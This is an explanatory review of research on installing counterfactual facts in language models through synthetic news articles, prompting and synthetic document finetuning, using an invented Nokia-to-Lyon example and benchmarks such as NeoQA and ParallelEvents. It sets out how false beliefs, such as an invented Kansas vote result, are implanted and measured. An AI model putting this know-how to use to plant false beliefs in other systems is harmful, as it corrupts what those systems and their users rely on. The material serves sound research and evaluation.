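# Synthetic news articles as a way to install counterfactual facts in language models

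## What it means to install a fact with a written article

Large language models learn most of what they know about the world from text collected before a cutoff date. Researchers often want to find out how a model reasons from a fact outside that text, such as an election held last week or a merger that never took place. One way is to have a strong language model, the *writer model*, write plausible news articles in which the fact is true, and to give those articles to the model under test, the *reader model*. A *counterfactual fact* is the statement that the researchers want the reader model to treat as true, which may be false or just not true yet.

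One practical reason to invent news is that tests built on real news become less useful as models train on later text. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on weekly multiple-choice news quizzes, dated June 2022 to September 2024, without giving it any articles to read. The model did better on the older quizzes, and its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, some months before its reported cutoff. For a model trained on later text, the drop would come later, and more of the quizzes would test memory. Invented news avoids this problem as long as it stays out of training data, which is why Glockner and colleagues released theirs in encrypted form.

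Other researchers are more interested in how models take in news. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, wrote 75 hypothetical news items with 375 questions about what follows from them. In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model is asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4. The answer, 28, does not appear in the item. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) explain in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* that the method is also useful to alignment researchers, because some evaluations are uninformative unless the model accepts a false premise as true.

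### Facts as triples, and where answers come from

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of the Space Needle (subject), "is located in the city of" (relation) and Seattle (object). To change the fact, researchers keep the subject and relation and replace the object.

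In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues distinguish a modification, which replaces an object the model already holds, from an injection, which supplies one the model lacks. A footballer's change of team is a modification for a model that knows the old team. The winner of a future tournament is an injection for every model. The same sentence can be either, depending on what the model learned in training, so researchers have to test what the model knows before giving it any articles.

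A reader model can draw an answer from its *parametric knowledge*, which is what training has stored in its weights, or from the *context*, which is the text before the question in the prompt. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the official language of Austria as an example. A model can recall that the language is German, and it can also adapt when instructed in the prompt to pretend that it is Tagalog.

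The two sources can conflict. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt in which Harry hugs Voldemort, followed by a question about how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are. Most of what the model has learned about the pair suggests they are enemies, and one hug may not outweigh that. If Susie hugs Alia instead, the model has little else to go on. The two cases differ in the model's *prior*, which is how probable it finds each answer before seeing the new fact. In one model that Du and colleagues examined closely, context changed the answers less for entities the model was likely to know well.

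### An invented example: Nokia moves to Lyon

Nokia has its headquarters in Espoo, Finland. Suppose researchers want a reader model to treat as true the invented claim that the headquarters have moved to Lyon. They can write this edit as a triple, (Nokia, headquarters location, Espoo → Lyon), or as a bare statement, "Nokia has moved its headquarters from Espoo to Lyon."

A writer model asked for a news report might produce four short paragraphs. The first could report the completed move and the board vote behind it. The second would give reasons, perhaps closeness to customers, and quote a made-up spokesperson. The third would cover reaction from Espoo, where a made-up union official calls the move a betrayal of Finnish staff. The last might give true background, such as Nokia's founding in 1865 and its share listing in Helsinki. Everything around the bare statement is the *scaffold*. It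 includes the narrative, the named sources and the *entity background*, meaning facts about the people, places or organisations involved that researchers take from a knowledge base.

The researchers could then ask the reader model three questions.

| Question | Likely answer without the article | Expected answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| In which city does Nokia have its headquarters? | Espoo | Lyon |
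| In which country does Nokia have its headquarters? | Finland | France |
| Would Finnish unions welcome or oppose a move of Nokia's headquarters abroad? | Oppose | Oppose |

"Lyon" appears in the article, so the model only has to copy it. If the writer model kept "France" out of the article, the reader model must combine the new fact with something it has already learned about Lyon to give that answer. A question that chains two or more facts in this way is a *multi-hop question*. The answer "Oppose" is the same in both columns. Anyone who knows roughly how unions react to losing a head office can guess it, and the made-up union official also reveals it.

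Du and colleagues offer a way to put a number on how far a context moves a model. Let p(a | q) be the probability of answer a when the model sees only the question q, and p(a | c, q) the probability when the context c comes first. Their persuasion score is the sum, over all answers a, of

p(a | c, q) × log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

and it is zero when the context changes nothing. Take some made-up figures. A reader model that gives Espoo 99 percent and Lyon 1 percent before the article, and Lyon 95 percent and Espoo 5 percent after it, yields a score of about 4.2 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If "oppose" rises from 95 to 97 percent, the score is about 0.005. The model gets both questions right, yet the article did almost nothing for the second answer.

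A high score can also mislead, because it counts any shift in the answers, whatever part of the article caused it. If the writer model had put "France" in the headline, the tested model would score just as well on the country question without any reasoning. An *update* is only the change that the new fact itself causes. Anything else in the article or the question that points to an answer is a *contextual cue*.

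A bare statement, shown without the article, leaves many consequences open, such as whether Nokia is still a Finnish company and whether the staff in Espoo keep their jobs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, argue that a lone triple doesn't indicate which existing knowledge stays fixed while the model works out the consequences (they call this fixed part the *deduction anchor*), and that a description of the event settles some of it. The text around the fact therefore helps clarify its consequences, but the sentences that do this are often the same ones that leak them.

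### Two routes into the model

An article can influence a reader model through the prompt or through training. If the article is in the prompt, the weights don't change, and the effect ends when the article is removed. Training on the article changes the weights, so the effect can remain when the model is questioned later without the article in the prompt.

Prompting and finetuning give quite different results. *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) supplied each false fact either as a triple or as a Wikipedia-style paragraph that ChatGPT wrote from the triple. With Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, a prompting method reached 95 percent accuracy from triples and 75 percent from paragraphs. LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights, reached 91 percent from triples and 6 percent from paragraphs. Park and colleagues saw a similar divide in Qwen 2.5 models with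 3 billion parameters or more, which answered well with the news item in the prompt but poorly after plain finetuning on it.

A single paragraph gives a model little to train on, though. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had far more success training a model on 40,000 generated documents about one fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Training on many generated documents that treat the chosen fact as true is called *synthetic document finetuning*.

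### From single edits to invented worlds

The method grew out of attempts to edit facts one at a time. In 2022, Meng and colleagues altered the weights of a single layer in a GPT model so that it would place the Space Needle in Paris, and they built CounterFact, a dataset of similar false statements. A year later, Cohen and colleagues tested whether such edits carry over to their *ripple effects*, the other facts that change if the new fact is true. Across some 5,000 edits, methods that rewrite weights often failed this test, and stating the new fact in the prompt scored best. In 2024, researchers began to replace bare triples (subject, relation, object) with descriptions of events. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write descriptions for CounterFact entries that could pass as future events, while *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024) filled event templates with entities from Wikidata, a public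 database of facts stored as such triples. The 2025 dataset NeoQA covers whole fictional news worlds, with 15 timelines of ten events each and 1,800 articles about them. The same year, Slocum and colleagues used much harder tests of whether models believe facts learned from synthetic documents. In September 2026, *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, by Zheng, Shao and colleagues, presented linked events set in the years 2030 to 2035, with news articles of about a thousand words as training text. Sutradhar and Roger have since combined training with prompting, by training one model on documents about thousands of facts so that it will accept a new one from its prompt.

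### Believing, going along, and answering from the prior

The main doubt about this work is that when a reader model gives the desired answer, the new fact may have had little to do with it. The writer model may have written the answer into the article, the entity background may point to it, or the question may suggest it. The two models have also usually been trained on similar text, so they tend to predict the same reactions to an event. If the writer model adds a union protest to the article and the reader model predicts one, their agreement is no evidence that either has reasoned from the move to Lyon.

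A reader model that answers as the researchers hoped may believe the fact, though "believe" needs care with language models. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that they have a collection of belief-like tendencies in behaviour rather than crisp, checkable beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) leaves open when a model resembles a rational agent and when it is closer to a simulator of agents or a database. Most experimenters settle for a working definition, under which a model believes that Nokia is in Lyon if it uses the fact unprompted wherever the fact matters and maintains it when someone objects. Slocum and colleagues also check whether the model internally represents the implanted claim as it represents true statements, and they call the whole measure *belief depth*.

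The model may instead be going along with the prompt without believing the fact. For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the best one. Llama 3.3 70B then used the fact in practical tasks such as writing code, but often gave it up when a second model argued against it for four turns. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether the model names the prompt as its source. Before any training, Qwen3-8B followed a false fact from its prompt in 30 percent of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 percent of responses. Not citing the prompt is weak evidence of belief, because a model can learn to stop mentioning it. Sutradhar and Roger say that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model believes a fact or is going along with it.

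How much the difference between supposing and believing matters depends on what the researchers are studying. Someone who only supposes that Nokia has moved can still work out that its head office is now in France, and that may be enough for a test of reasoning. It is not enough for a study of how a model acts when it believes the premise.

The remaining possibility is that the model is answering from its prior and would have given the same answer without the article. Slocum and colleagues found this with facts dated after the model's cutoff. They had picked newsworthy real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in each false version the event did not happen. Because the real events were surprising, the false versions were more plausible, and the unmodified model chose them at a high rate when it gave an answer. Glockner and colleagues found a milder case in their news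 quizzes. On news from after its training, GPT-4 Turbo scored above the 25 percent expected from random guessing, probably because common sense rules out some of the wrong options.

The answers "Lyon" and "France" to the Nokia questions are evidence that the model isn't relying on its prior, which favours Espoo and Finland, but they don't show whether it believes the article or is going along with it. The answer "Oppose" is compatible with all three explanations.

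## Choosing the fact and settling what else changes with it

Before anyone writes an article, researchers choose the fact and decide what else becomes true along with it. If the reader model initially assigns the fact a very low probability, it may never learn the fact, and if the probability is already fairly high, the model will appear to have learned the fact whatever the article contains. Researchers need to decide what else changes so that questions about the fact's consequences have right answers.

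### Edits, future events and invented worlds

The oldest approach is to contradict the real world by replacing the object of a true triple. CounterFact does this, as does MQuAKE-CF, a set of false edits with multi-hop questions. One MQuAKE-CF edit moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. Cohen and colleagues drew each false object from objects of the same type, so one city replaces another. The resulting sentence is well formed but may not be believable. In one of their examples, Bill Gates's wife becomes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, a sixteenth-century Italian noblewoman.

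The advantage of an edit like this is that "Oceania" can hardly come from the model's prior, but many other facts depend on the old one. Cohen and colleagues call the number of facts that an edit affects its *severity*. Moving Rome to France changes which country the Colosseum is in and what language people in the city speak, whereas giving the musician Prince another sibling changes very little. They tested only facts within two steps of the edit, and still found that models made more logical errors after edits to frequently mentioned entities.

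A plausible future event contradicts much less. In ParallelEvents, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the Los Angeles County community of South Whittier becomes its own city. The researchers kept what people already know about the early 2030s, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament.

Researchers can also invent the whole world, as Glockner and colleagues did for NeoQA. A reader model has no stored facts about an invented company, so it has nothing to override, but it also has little to combine the new fact with. If no article mentions which country an invented city is in, the model can't supply the country from memory, so the researchers have to write every link of a multi-hop question into the text. A fictional setting also doesn't remove the model's general expectations, such as that unions object when a large employer leaves.

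### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false facts into four classes by how much of the model's existing knowledge each fact contradicts. The egregious class has nine facts, and the other three have five each.

| Class | Example of a false fact | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on a closer look |
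| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | News in the training data, but not general knowledge |
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |

These classes are rough, so Slocum and colleagues also tried to measure plausibility in the model itself. The unmodified model's ratings of each fact from 1 to 10 only weakly predicted how well training would implant it. A better predictor was the probability the unmodified model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option. This probability explained around 60 percent of the variation between facts on most of the researchers' measures. Anyone choosing facts for a test can make the same check in advance with little effort.

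The correlation needs some care, though, because a score after training includes any agreement the model already had. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's answers agree with a false fact 80 percent of the time before training and 95 percent after. Training has added 15 points, so the 95 percent figure reported alone would mostly reflect the model's prior.

This is a concern for the after-cutoff class, where the unmodified model already agreed with the false versions at a high rate. Refusals also make the comparison harder. On open-ended questions about these events, the unmodified model declined to answer about half the time, often on the grounds that the event came after its cutoff. The finetuned model declined about 20 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues scored only the answers they received, so the two models' scores cover different sets of questions. Training may have had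 some of its effect by making the model more willing to answer.

### The cost of overwriting a well-known fact

Zheng and colleagues tried to estimate how strongly models have learned the facts that older benchmarks overwrite. For each edit, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the original object. The United Kingdom and Europe appear together in 120,340 articles. The share of pairs that appear together in at least 1,000 articles is 38.43 percent in MQuAKE-CF, 10.16 percent in CounterFact and 0.39 percent in ParallelEvents. South Whittier and Los Angeles County, for instance, appear together in 123 articles.

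The count is only a proxy for what a model has learned. It doesn't take the relation into account, so an article about British exports to Europe counts as much as one about Britain being in Europe. Part of the gap also comes from the design of ParallelEvents, because Wikipedia has no earlier mentions of an invented typhoon.

Zheng and colleagues argue that strong associations of this kind make a false edit hard to reason from. For example, they ask which countries would be most likely to win the 2028 European Football Championship if the United Kingdom were in Oceania. It isn't clear whether England could enter. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on high-count edits with 42 related questions each, and it answered 17.86 percent of the questions correctly.

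That number is hard to use. Zheng and colleagues say in their main text that the model got this score after finetuning on the edits, but in an appendix they say it came from putting the edits in the prompt. They also don't report a matching score for edits with low counts, and without one we can't tell whether the old associations caused the failure.

Another of their experiments suggests that false edits can spread to related questions as intended, but can also change answers that should stay the same. They trained the same model on 100 false edits from a corrected version of MQuAKE, using pairs of answers in which the new object was preferred to the old one. The model scored 76 percent on new questions whose answers should change. On questions about the same or similar entities whose answers should stay the same, it scored only 10 percent, compared with 54 percent without this training.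 Adding examples of unchanged facts to the training data raised that score to 52 percent, with 77 percent on the changed answers.

The more firmly a model holds the old fact, the more confidently researchers can attribute a changed answer to the article, but the more existing knowledge the training must override. A plausible future event conflicts with less of that knowledge, but the model may already predict it.

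Nokia's invented move to Lyon suggests a partial solution. The event is believable because companies do move their headquarters, but before reading the article, a model has no particular reason to name Lyon over any other city. The winner of a future World Cup has the same property, but the fall of the Assad regime does not, because a question about it has in effect two answers, and before the event the false one looked more likely.

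### What a bare edit leaves open

A single new fact can fit many possible worlds. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* gives the example of a model that learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades under the name of belief revision. David Lewis proposed picking the world most similar to the actual one, but often nobody can say which world that is. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be little reason to prefer one new address to another. If the moon were made of cheese, it would be hard even to begin listing what else would be different. For example, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

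Two models with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same fact, so a test with a single answer key may mark a rational answer wrong.

Liu and colleagues formalize the problem in EvEdit, starting with K, the set of statements a model knows. A statement belongs to K if the model correctly completes a test prompt for it with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is below one half.

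The *deductive closure* of K, written B(K), is everything that follows logically from K. Nobody can write down all the rules of deduction for everyday knowledge, so Liu and colleagues use a language model instead. They count a statement as following from K if the model gives it with high probability when K is in the prompt. This model doesn't have to be the one being edited, and they suggest that a more capable one may work better.

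Next comes the edit E, which is the set of new statements. The deduction anchor, A, is the part of K that stays fixed. The *editing boundary* is B(A ∪ E), meaning everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. To make the edit, they remove from K each statement that the editing boundary contradicts, add E, and take the closure of the result:

D = { p in K : not-p is in B(A ∪ E) }

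K′ = B( (K without D) ∪ E )

The procedure works only if the knowledge left after the removal is consistent with the editing boundary. If it isn't, the edited knowledge contains a contradiction, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Liu and colleagues call this *knowledge explosion*.

#### Holding nothing fixed

A model may have learned that Nokia's headquarters are in Espoo, that they are in Finland, and that Lyon is in France. For simplicity, this example treats it as a rule of logic that a company has its headquarters in only one city and that a city lies in only one country. An edit that places the headquarters in Lyon directly contradicts only the first fact. But the other two can't both be true if the headquarters are in Lyon, so at least one of them must also be dropped.

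Suppose the researchers hold nothing fixed, so the anchor is empty. "The headquarters are in France" then lies outside the editing boundary, because it depends on Lyon being in France, which isn't in the anchor. Nothing in the boundary contradicts "The headquarters are in Finland", so that statement stays in K, as does "Lyon is in France". The edited model ends up with three statements that can't all be true: the headquarters are in Lyon, Lyon is in France, and the headquarters are in Finland. Liu and colleagues call this the *no-anchor fallacy*. They think most earlier editing work committed it by treating the consequences of an edit as little more than paraphrases of it.

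#### Holding everything fixed

The opposite policy is to hold fixed every statement that the edit alone doesn't contradict. The anchor then contains both "Lyon is in France" and "Nokia's headquarters are in Finland". If the edit moves the headquarters to Lyon, the first statement implies that the headquarters are in France, and the second implies that Lyon is in Finland. Both deductions are valid, so the editing boundary contradicts itself. This policy is the *max-anchor fallacy*, and Liu and colleagues say that Cohen and colleagues implicitly assumed it.

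A workable anchor has to leave something out. If the researchers keep "Lyon is in France" and give up "Nokia's headquarters are in Finland", the edit has the consequences that most people would expect. They could also keep the headquarters in Finland and give up the fact that Lyon is in France, which would be odd but consistent.

Liu and colleagues prove that a workable anchor exists for any edit of this kind. Their proof goes through the known facts one by one and keeps each one that is consistent with the edit and the facts already kept. A different order can therefore lead to a different anchor, and logic alone doesn't favour either. People choose France because they know that it is companies rather than cities that move.

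The geographical questions in this example are easy to settle. The edit alone also leaves other questions open, such as whether Nokia still counts as a Finnish company, and the choice for those is less obvious.

### How an event description fixes the anchor

An event description settles some of these questions without listing what stays the same. A report that Nokia's board voted for the move shows that the company moved and that geography did not change. A sentence saying that Nokia's shares are listed in Helsinki keeps that fact unchanged too.

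For EvEdit, GPT-3.5 discarded about 7,000 of CounterFact's nearly 22,000 edits because they could not happen as future events, which left 15,157 to describe. In one description, the musician Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023 and takes up the piano in 2024. Her years as a violinist remain true, so the edit leaves no ambiguity about whether they happened. In another, the band Anaal Nathrakh starts out in Birmingham and later moves to Philadelphia, so the place where it formed doesn't change.

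Liu and colleagues tested whether this makes models more certain of their answers. To show the effect of a bare edit, they told models that one city was near another city in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The top answer was less probable than when they asked the question alone. Such a statement doesn't specify which of the two cities is in an unexpected place. The drop seemed larger in models that were better at reasoning, which is some evidence that stronger models won't solve the problem.

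They then gave models either the bare fact or the event description and asked the same questions. The models were Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023. For each question, the researchers sampled five answers and averaged their log probabilities, treating a higher average as a sign of greater certainty. The event descriptions generally made the models more certain.

However, GPT-3.5 had written the questions from the event descriptions, so the answer was often in the text. For example, one question was when Yasuda discovered her passion for the piano, and the description gives the year. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with questions written from the bare triples, which ought to favour the bare fact. The model was still more certain with the event descriptions, so copying is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the test measures certainty rather than accuracy,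 and it can't show whether a model became more certain because the description fixed the anchor or because something in it hinted at an answer.

Even a full description leaves gaps, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For each event, they included one question that the text doesn't answer, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practises, with "I don't know" as the correct response. They then trained Llama 2 7B on the events and on questions and answers that the model had produced itself. In question answering, the trained model responded "I don't know" to 32 percent of the unanswerable questions, and 30 percent of its "I don't know" responses were correct. Giving that response at random would have been correct 20 percent of the time, since one question in five was unanswerable.

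One of their printed examples shows how a model fills such a gap. Asked how long Yasuda had played the violin professionally before she discovered the piano, the model answered ten years, although the description in its prompt doesn't include when she started. The training method treats answers like this one as consequences of the event.

### Universe contexts

In 2025, Slocum and colleagues used a longer description for the same purpose. Their *universe context* is a detailed, multi-paragraph account of a world in which the false fact is true. It contains background, supporting reasoning and possible implications, and the writer model bases all its documents on it. As an example of why this helps, they note that if gravity followed an inverse cube law, either the length of Earth's year would change or some mechanism would keep it the same. The claim alone doesn't determine which.

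Another of their false facts concerns the August 2022 vote in which Kansans rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In the false version, the amendment passes by 52 percent to 48 because of high turnout in rural counties. Its passage triggers a six-week abortion ban and leads several other states to speed up amendments of their own. The false version also changes the amendment's name from "Value Them Both" to "Value the Unborn".

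The added detail makes the false world more coherent, and Slocum and colleagues found that documents implanted a fact better when they were more consistent with the universe context. For a method that edits weights directly, they had to break the account into single sentences without the connecting text. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" was too short for the model to connect with the rest of the story, but longer sentences made the edits less precise.

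The drawback is that the universe context now contains the answers to many questions researchers might want to ask. If the model had learned only the bare fact, asking whether the Kansas vote influenced other states would be a reasonable test of its reasoning. Because the training documents are based on the universe context, a correct answer may only show that the model remembers them. In one debate, the trained model defended the false result by citing the rural turnout, a detail that comes straight from the universe context.

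### Deciding the consequences in advance

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by building a world in which they set the rules. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, the researchers took entities and relations from Wikidata and chose which properties depend on which. For instance, a person's place of education makes some occupations more likely than others. They generated a large set of simple sentences about this world and trained a small language model on them from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by fixed rules, to the same data and used its outputs as the correct answers.

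To find the probability of an occupation, the Bayesian model considers each school that the person may have attended:

P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of people from the new school become politicians, compared with 10 percent from the old one. If an edit raises the probability that someone attended the new school to 95 percent and leaves 5 percent for the old one, the probability that they are a politician becomes 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 57.5 percent. The size of the change depends on how strong the evidence for the new school is. A bare edit doesn't include that information, so the researchers had to specify it for every edit.

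One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new school but not the new occupation. Across all edits that should have changed a dependent answer like this, the model gave the correct answer 1 percent of the time.

The model had only 83 million parameters, and the researchers made each edit by finetuning it on a single sentence. The result therefore gives little idea of how a much larger model would reason from a full article. But the small model certainly failed, because the researchers had fixed the right answers beforehand, using rules of a kind that don't exist for real companies and governments.

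### Who chooses the anchor

Researchers could also list by hand the facts to hold fixed, an alternative that Liu and colleagues mention but didn't try. For Nokia, they could decide before any writing that Lyon stays in France and that the shares stay listed in Helsinki. They could mark the city and country of the headquarters as changed, and the future of the staff in Espoo as undecided. They would then give the writer model the list as instructions and could check the finished article against it.

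Without such a list, whoever writes the event makes the choice, and that is usually a language model. In EvEdit, GPT-3.5 judged which edits were possible and wrote both the events and the questions, including the questions that the events were supposed to leave open. The formal definitions allow this, since under them a language model also determines what counts as following from the edit. A better model will make fewer logical mistakes, but many consequences of an event have to be forecast rather than deduced, such as whether Nokia would cut jobs in Espoo after the move.

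A writer model given only the edit has to predict what happens to the jobs in Espoo or avoid the subject, and its choice will reflect what it has learned about how companies behave. If it writes that Nokia cuts jobs there, and the researchers take their answer key from the article, they will count job cuts as a consequence of the move. A reader model that has learned the same thing about companies will answer the question correctly without the article.

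## Building the articles from a knowledge base

Researchers can limit what a writer model makes up by giving it a fixed set of facts and checking the finished article against them. ParallelEvents and NeoQA both use this method. ParallelEvents sets its events in the real world a few years from now, so they have to fit with what is already true. NeoQA uses an invented world, where the main risk is that the model retells real events under new names.

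### ParallelEvents: new events in the format of old ones

Wikidata describes events of the same type with similar fields. An earthquake's entry may have a date, a location and a number of deaths, while a football tournament's may have a host and a winner. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model real entries and had it write new ones in the same format for events between 2030 and 2035. Each filled-in field is a triple, such as (Typhoon Kael, location, Japan) or (Typhoon Kael, wind speed, 130 knots).

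A shared format also lets researchers link events. To create a disaster caused by another, the team gave the model the entry for the first disaster and a real example of the second type, and required the new entry to include a "has cause" field pointing to the first. For example, Typhoon Kael causes floods in Okinawa. Because the data records this link, the researchers can ask about the floods by referring to the typhoon, and they know the answer without consulting a model.

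To keep the model from favouring certain regions or severities, the researchers had it list possible values first, then sampled evenly from the list. They left known facts about the period unchanged, since a reader model may already have learned them.

Two people then checked that each event made sense on its own (a typhoon's severity must match its wind speed, for example) and fit with the others (no two disasters can happen in the same place at the same time). They discarded and regenerated 26.67 percent of the events because they were incoherent, unrealistic or too similar to others. In the events they accepted, they edited about 35 percent of the entities by hand. The most common problems were duplicates (of coaches, for instance), dates in the wrong order and impossible tournament brackets. The model's vote counts for elections were also inconsistent, so people set realistic ranges for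 the parties and combined them with random numbers. The whole dataset took about 350 hours to build.

Both people checked the same fifth of the events and largely agreed on which fields needed editing (Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The errors were therefore mostly clear-cut, though finding them took a long time.

#### From facts to articles

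GPT-4.1 used a list of facts, written as plain sentences, to write 6 to 15 articles about each event. Zheng and colleagues varied the articles so that no single slant would dominate. Some were running updates, others looked back on the event, and the tone could be optimistic or pessimistic. For a sports final, the model covered both the winning and the losing team.

The prompt forbids the writer model to make up exact details, such as statistics or vote totals, or to use quotations or any real name that isn't on the list. The model may add the community's reaction and "plausible future implications". These additions make an article read like news, but they are also the writer model's predictions.

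GPT-4.1 then checked the articles one paragraph at a time. It received the list of established facts, the whole article and the paragraph, and rewrote the paragraph if it contradicted the list or the rest of the article. Next, it extracted new facts from the paragraph, including effects and reactions, and added them to the list. It rewrote 30.89 percent of the paragraphs.

The growing list keeps articles about the same event from contradicting one another, but it also turns guesses into established facts. Suppose the first article about Typhoon Kael says that tourism in Okinawa stays low for a year. Nothing on the list contradicts this, so the sentence stays and the claim goes on the list. If a later article says that tourists came back within weeks, the model rewrites it to match, and several articles end up reporting a slump that no researcher chose.

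This matters because the causal questions in ParallelEvents are about such consequences, including changes in economic activity and social behaviour. Zheng and colleagues kept the overlap between their training and test questions to 1.79 percent, but they don't describe a similar check of the articles. They say that verification also removes details the model can't verify, but the prompt they print covers only contradictions. A model trained on the articles may therefore have read the answers to some of the causal questions.

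### NeoQA: an invented world that keeps its own records

Glockner and colleagues generated their dataset with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They first asked a model to list 20 news genres, 20 types of event for each genre and ten one-sentence summaries for each type. They then drew 15 of these 4,000 summaries at random to start their timelines.

The model expanded each summary into a ten-sentence outline, then inserted up to two sentences of detail after each sentence. Every sentence in the outline contained one piece of information and had its own ID, so the researchers could track that information through the articles and questions. The model also checked the outline against earlier events in the timeline and corrected any contradictions.

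Next, the model listed the new names in the outline, and the researchers' code looked up each one on Wikipedia. If the search found a match, the model had to keep inventing names until one had no results. Each entity then received an entry in a knowledge base. The entry for a food blogger called Selvia Renek includes her date of birth, her height and her nationality, which is from an invented country. It also has a line for each event she takes part in. The model updated these entries after every event and used them when it wrote the next event.

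A model could still reproduce a real scandal with every name changed, so Glockner and colleagues chose part of the plot at random. After each event, the model generated possible next events, some good and some bad, and the code picked one at random. The model then wrote three mutually exclusive versions of that event, and the code again picked one at random. One timeline is about a dessert restaurant accused of unethical sourcing. In a version that the code didn't pick, the restaurant suspended operations for an internal audit.

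The second draw can change what the restaurant does about the accusations, but not whether things are going well for it, because the researchers' prompt requires all three versions to have the same topic, date and level of impact, and to be equally good or bad news. The first draw can change whether things are going well. Both draws are limited to developments that the model considers plausible enough to suggest.

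#### Articles from selected sentences

The articles come from four fictional newspapers, with progressive, conservative, objective and sensational profiles. For each newspaper, the model picked three groups of sentences from an event's outline and wrote one article from each group, which makes 12 articles per event.

Each article therefore leaves out part of the event on purpose. If a question depends on two sentences, the researchers can show the reader model the articles that contain one of them and withhold every article that contains the other. A careful reader model should then decline to answer.

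The writer model received basic descriptions of the entities, such as who was in charge of which company. It didn't receive their histories, which would have added information from outside the selected sentences.

Glockner and colleagues set the writer model to produce varied text, which also made it more likely to invent things. The model then corrected the draft in two passes. It first compared the draft with the selected sentences and removed or reworded unsupported claims, then added any selected detail that was missing.

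The first correction can leave unsupported statements in an article. The model can keep a statement if it words it as speculation or rumour, and the researchers tell the model not to revise the headline. In an article about Nokia, "Analysts expect unions to fight the move" could remain, and so could a headline that mentions France.

### What NeoQA's quality checks found

The model could see the whole timeline when it wrote its questions, so a question could depend on more than the sentences selected for it. To find such questions, Glockner and colleagues had the model answer its own questions using only the selected sentences. It failed on 926 of the 2,639 questions that were supposed to be answerable, usually because it judged the evidence insufficient.

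The second filter removed another 196 questions because the model could answer them with less than the selected evidence. All of these asked about the time between two events. In one case, the question gave both dates, so the reader model would only have had to subtract. Together, the two filters removed 42.5 percent of the questions. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the figure is high enough that the test is still worth running.

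The researchers didn't run the second filter on multi-hop questions. GPT-4 Turbo later answered 53.6 percent of a sample of these questions correctly without seeing any articles, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

They checked the articles with a smaller model trained to judge whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. They tested 380,880 pairs of articles and outline sentences. When an article was supposed to contain the sentence, the model found it there in 98.1 percent of cases. When the article was supposed to leave the sentence out, the model found it absent in 92.2 percent. In most of the remaining cases, the model gave no usable label, and it found an unwanted sentence in only 0.5 percent.

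That last figure makes the result look slightly better than it is, because most pairs matched an article with a sentence from a different event, which the article was unlikely to contain anyway. For sentences from the same event, the share was 0.9 percent, or about 250 pairs. When the researchers later matched articles to questions, they excluded articles for which the model's label conflicted with the intended one.

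A check like this can only find sentences that are already in the outline. If the writer model makes up a union protest, the check has no outline sentence to compare it with. Only the earlier correction for unsupported claims could remove the protest, and that correction allows rumours.

Finally, three annotators checked each of 350 questions. The majority agreed with the dataset's answer 94 percent of the time. Agreement was 100 percent for answerable multi-hop questions, compared with 87 percent for questions with an added detail that the evidence neither confirms nor rules out. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.52), even though their task was easier than the reader model's because they saw only the relevant articles or sentences, along with an explanation for each option. The result is good evidence that the answers follow from the text, but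 it doesn't show how many a person could have guessed, because the annotators never tried the questions without the text.

### Applying the procedure to Nokia

The two pipelines suggest a general procedure. Researchers retrieve background on the entities, list the statements the article must and must not contain, and have a model write the article. They then extract the article's claims, check them against the knowledge base and the list, and rewrite whatever doesn't fit.

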